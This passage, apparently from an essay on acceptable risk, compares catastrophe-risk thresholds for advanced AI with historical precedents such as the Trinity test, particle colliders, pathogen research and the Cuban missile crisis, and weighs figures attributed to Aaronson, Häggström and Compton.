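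California's 2025 law on advanced AI defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The HSE's limit for major accidents also uses 50 deaths, but it includes a frequency, while California's definition requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". The European Union's code of practice, also from 2025, leaves AI developers to set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk. OpenAI's first safety framework, as Häggström describes it, graded dangerous abilities from Low to Critical. A company can use such grades to decide when to add safeguards, but outsiders can't learn from them what chance of disaster the company would accept.

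In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, Aaronson described his "Faust parameter". He first defined it as the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept "in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions", which is narrower than the risk he would accept from continued AI development, and said his own might be as high as 2%. He separately put the chance that the AI race plays a central part in human extinction at about 2%, and thought it at least as likely to play a central part in saving humanity. He was working on safety at OpenAI when he wrote this in March 2023.

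Aaronson's 2% limit is almost 7,000 times the one attributed to Compton. If the catastrophe killed everyone, the expected toll would be 160 million people, most of whom would probably not give up their lives to settle the deepest questions in mathematics or physics. Aaronson can reasonably accept that risk for himself, but this can't justify imposing it on anyone else. Häggström declines to name his own limit but puts it far below the present risk, which he thinks is above 10%. He wants developers to show that the risk is small before they release a system, which is roughly what CERN at least tried to do.

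Ord and colleagues argue that this demand would not forbid every activity that somebody can imagine ending the world. When there is no plausible mechanism, as with dropping a pencil, they say that refraining is just as likely to cause a disaster as going ahead. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that AI is a different case, because the probabilities people give for catastrophe are far from tiny. It compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned against launching in the cold. Like people who warn about AI, those engineers had no large statistical trials to cite.

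### Taken and survived

| Decision | Estimated chance of disaster | Who decided | Expected benefit | Main justification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | Practically none, or just under 3 in a million | Leaders of a secret military project | Victory in the war | The risk was below a limit |
| Brookhaven collider | At most 2 in 100 million to 1 in 100,000 | The laboratory and the US government | Knowledge | The risk was negligible |
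| LHC | None given | CERN | Knowledge | There was no danger |
| Pathogen research | From 1 in 33 billion to 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year | Laboratories and their funders | Better protection against pandemics | The benefits outweighed the risk |
| Advanced AI | From below 0.01% to 25% | Mostly companies | Longer and richer lives | Large benefits, and rivals who would go ahead anyway |

The atmosphere did not burn and neither collider destroyed the Earth, but these outcomes are little evidence of whether the decisions were right. People can look back only on risks that humanity survived, and survival is weak evidence that an experiment was safe. Suppose you think a new experiment is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to carry a 10% risk of killing everyone. If everyone survives, the probability that it was safe rises only from 50% to 53%. If the possible risk were three in a million,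 the probability would barely change.

In 1979 scientists at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory calculated that no nuclear explosion could ignite the air or the oceans, so Trinity never exposed anyone to that danger. But whether the people in charge acted well depends on what they knew in 1945. Bethe's reasons were good, and a consequentialist or a believer in rights against serious risk could accept them, though an independent check would have made the decision easier to defend. Approving the Brookhaven collider was a worse decision, even though the collider was probably harmless too. The government relied partly on a report that contained a misinterpretation of its own figures, and as far as Kent knows, nobody sought approval again after the error was corrected.

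These precedents do little to justify accepting a 10% risk from AI. The physicists went ahead because they believed there was practically no danger. Compton, if Buck quoted him correctly, would have stopped at a risk more than 30,000 times smaller than that 10%.

Governments have run risks closer to 10%, but these were risks of nuclear war, which some people would probably survive. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 would end in war at between one in three and one in two. Kennedy had accepted that risk when he ordered a naval blockade of Cuba, and the crisis ended without war. Within a year, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct communications line to make another such crisis less dangerous.
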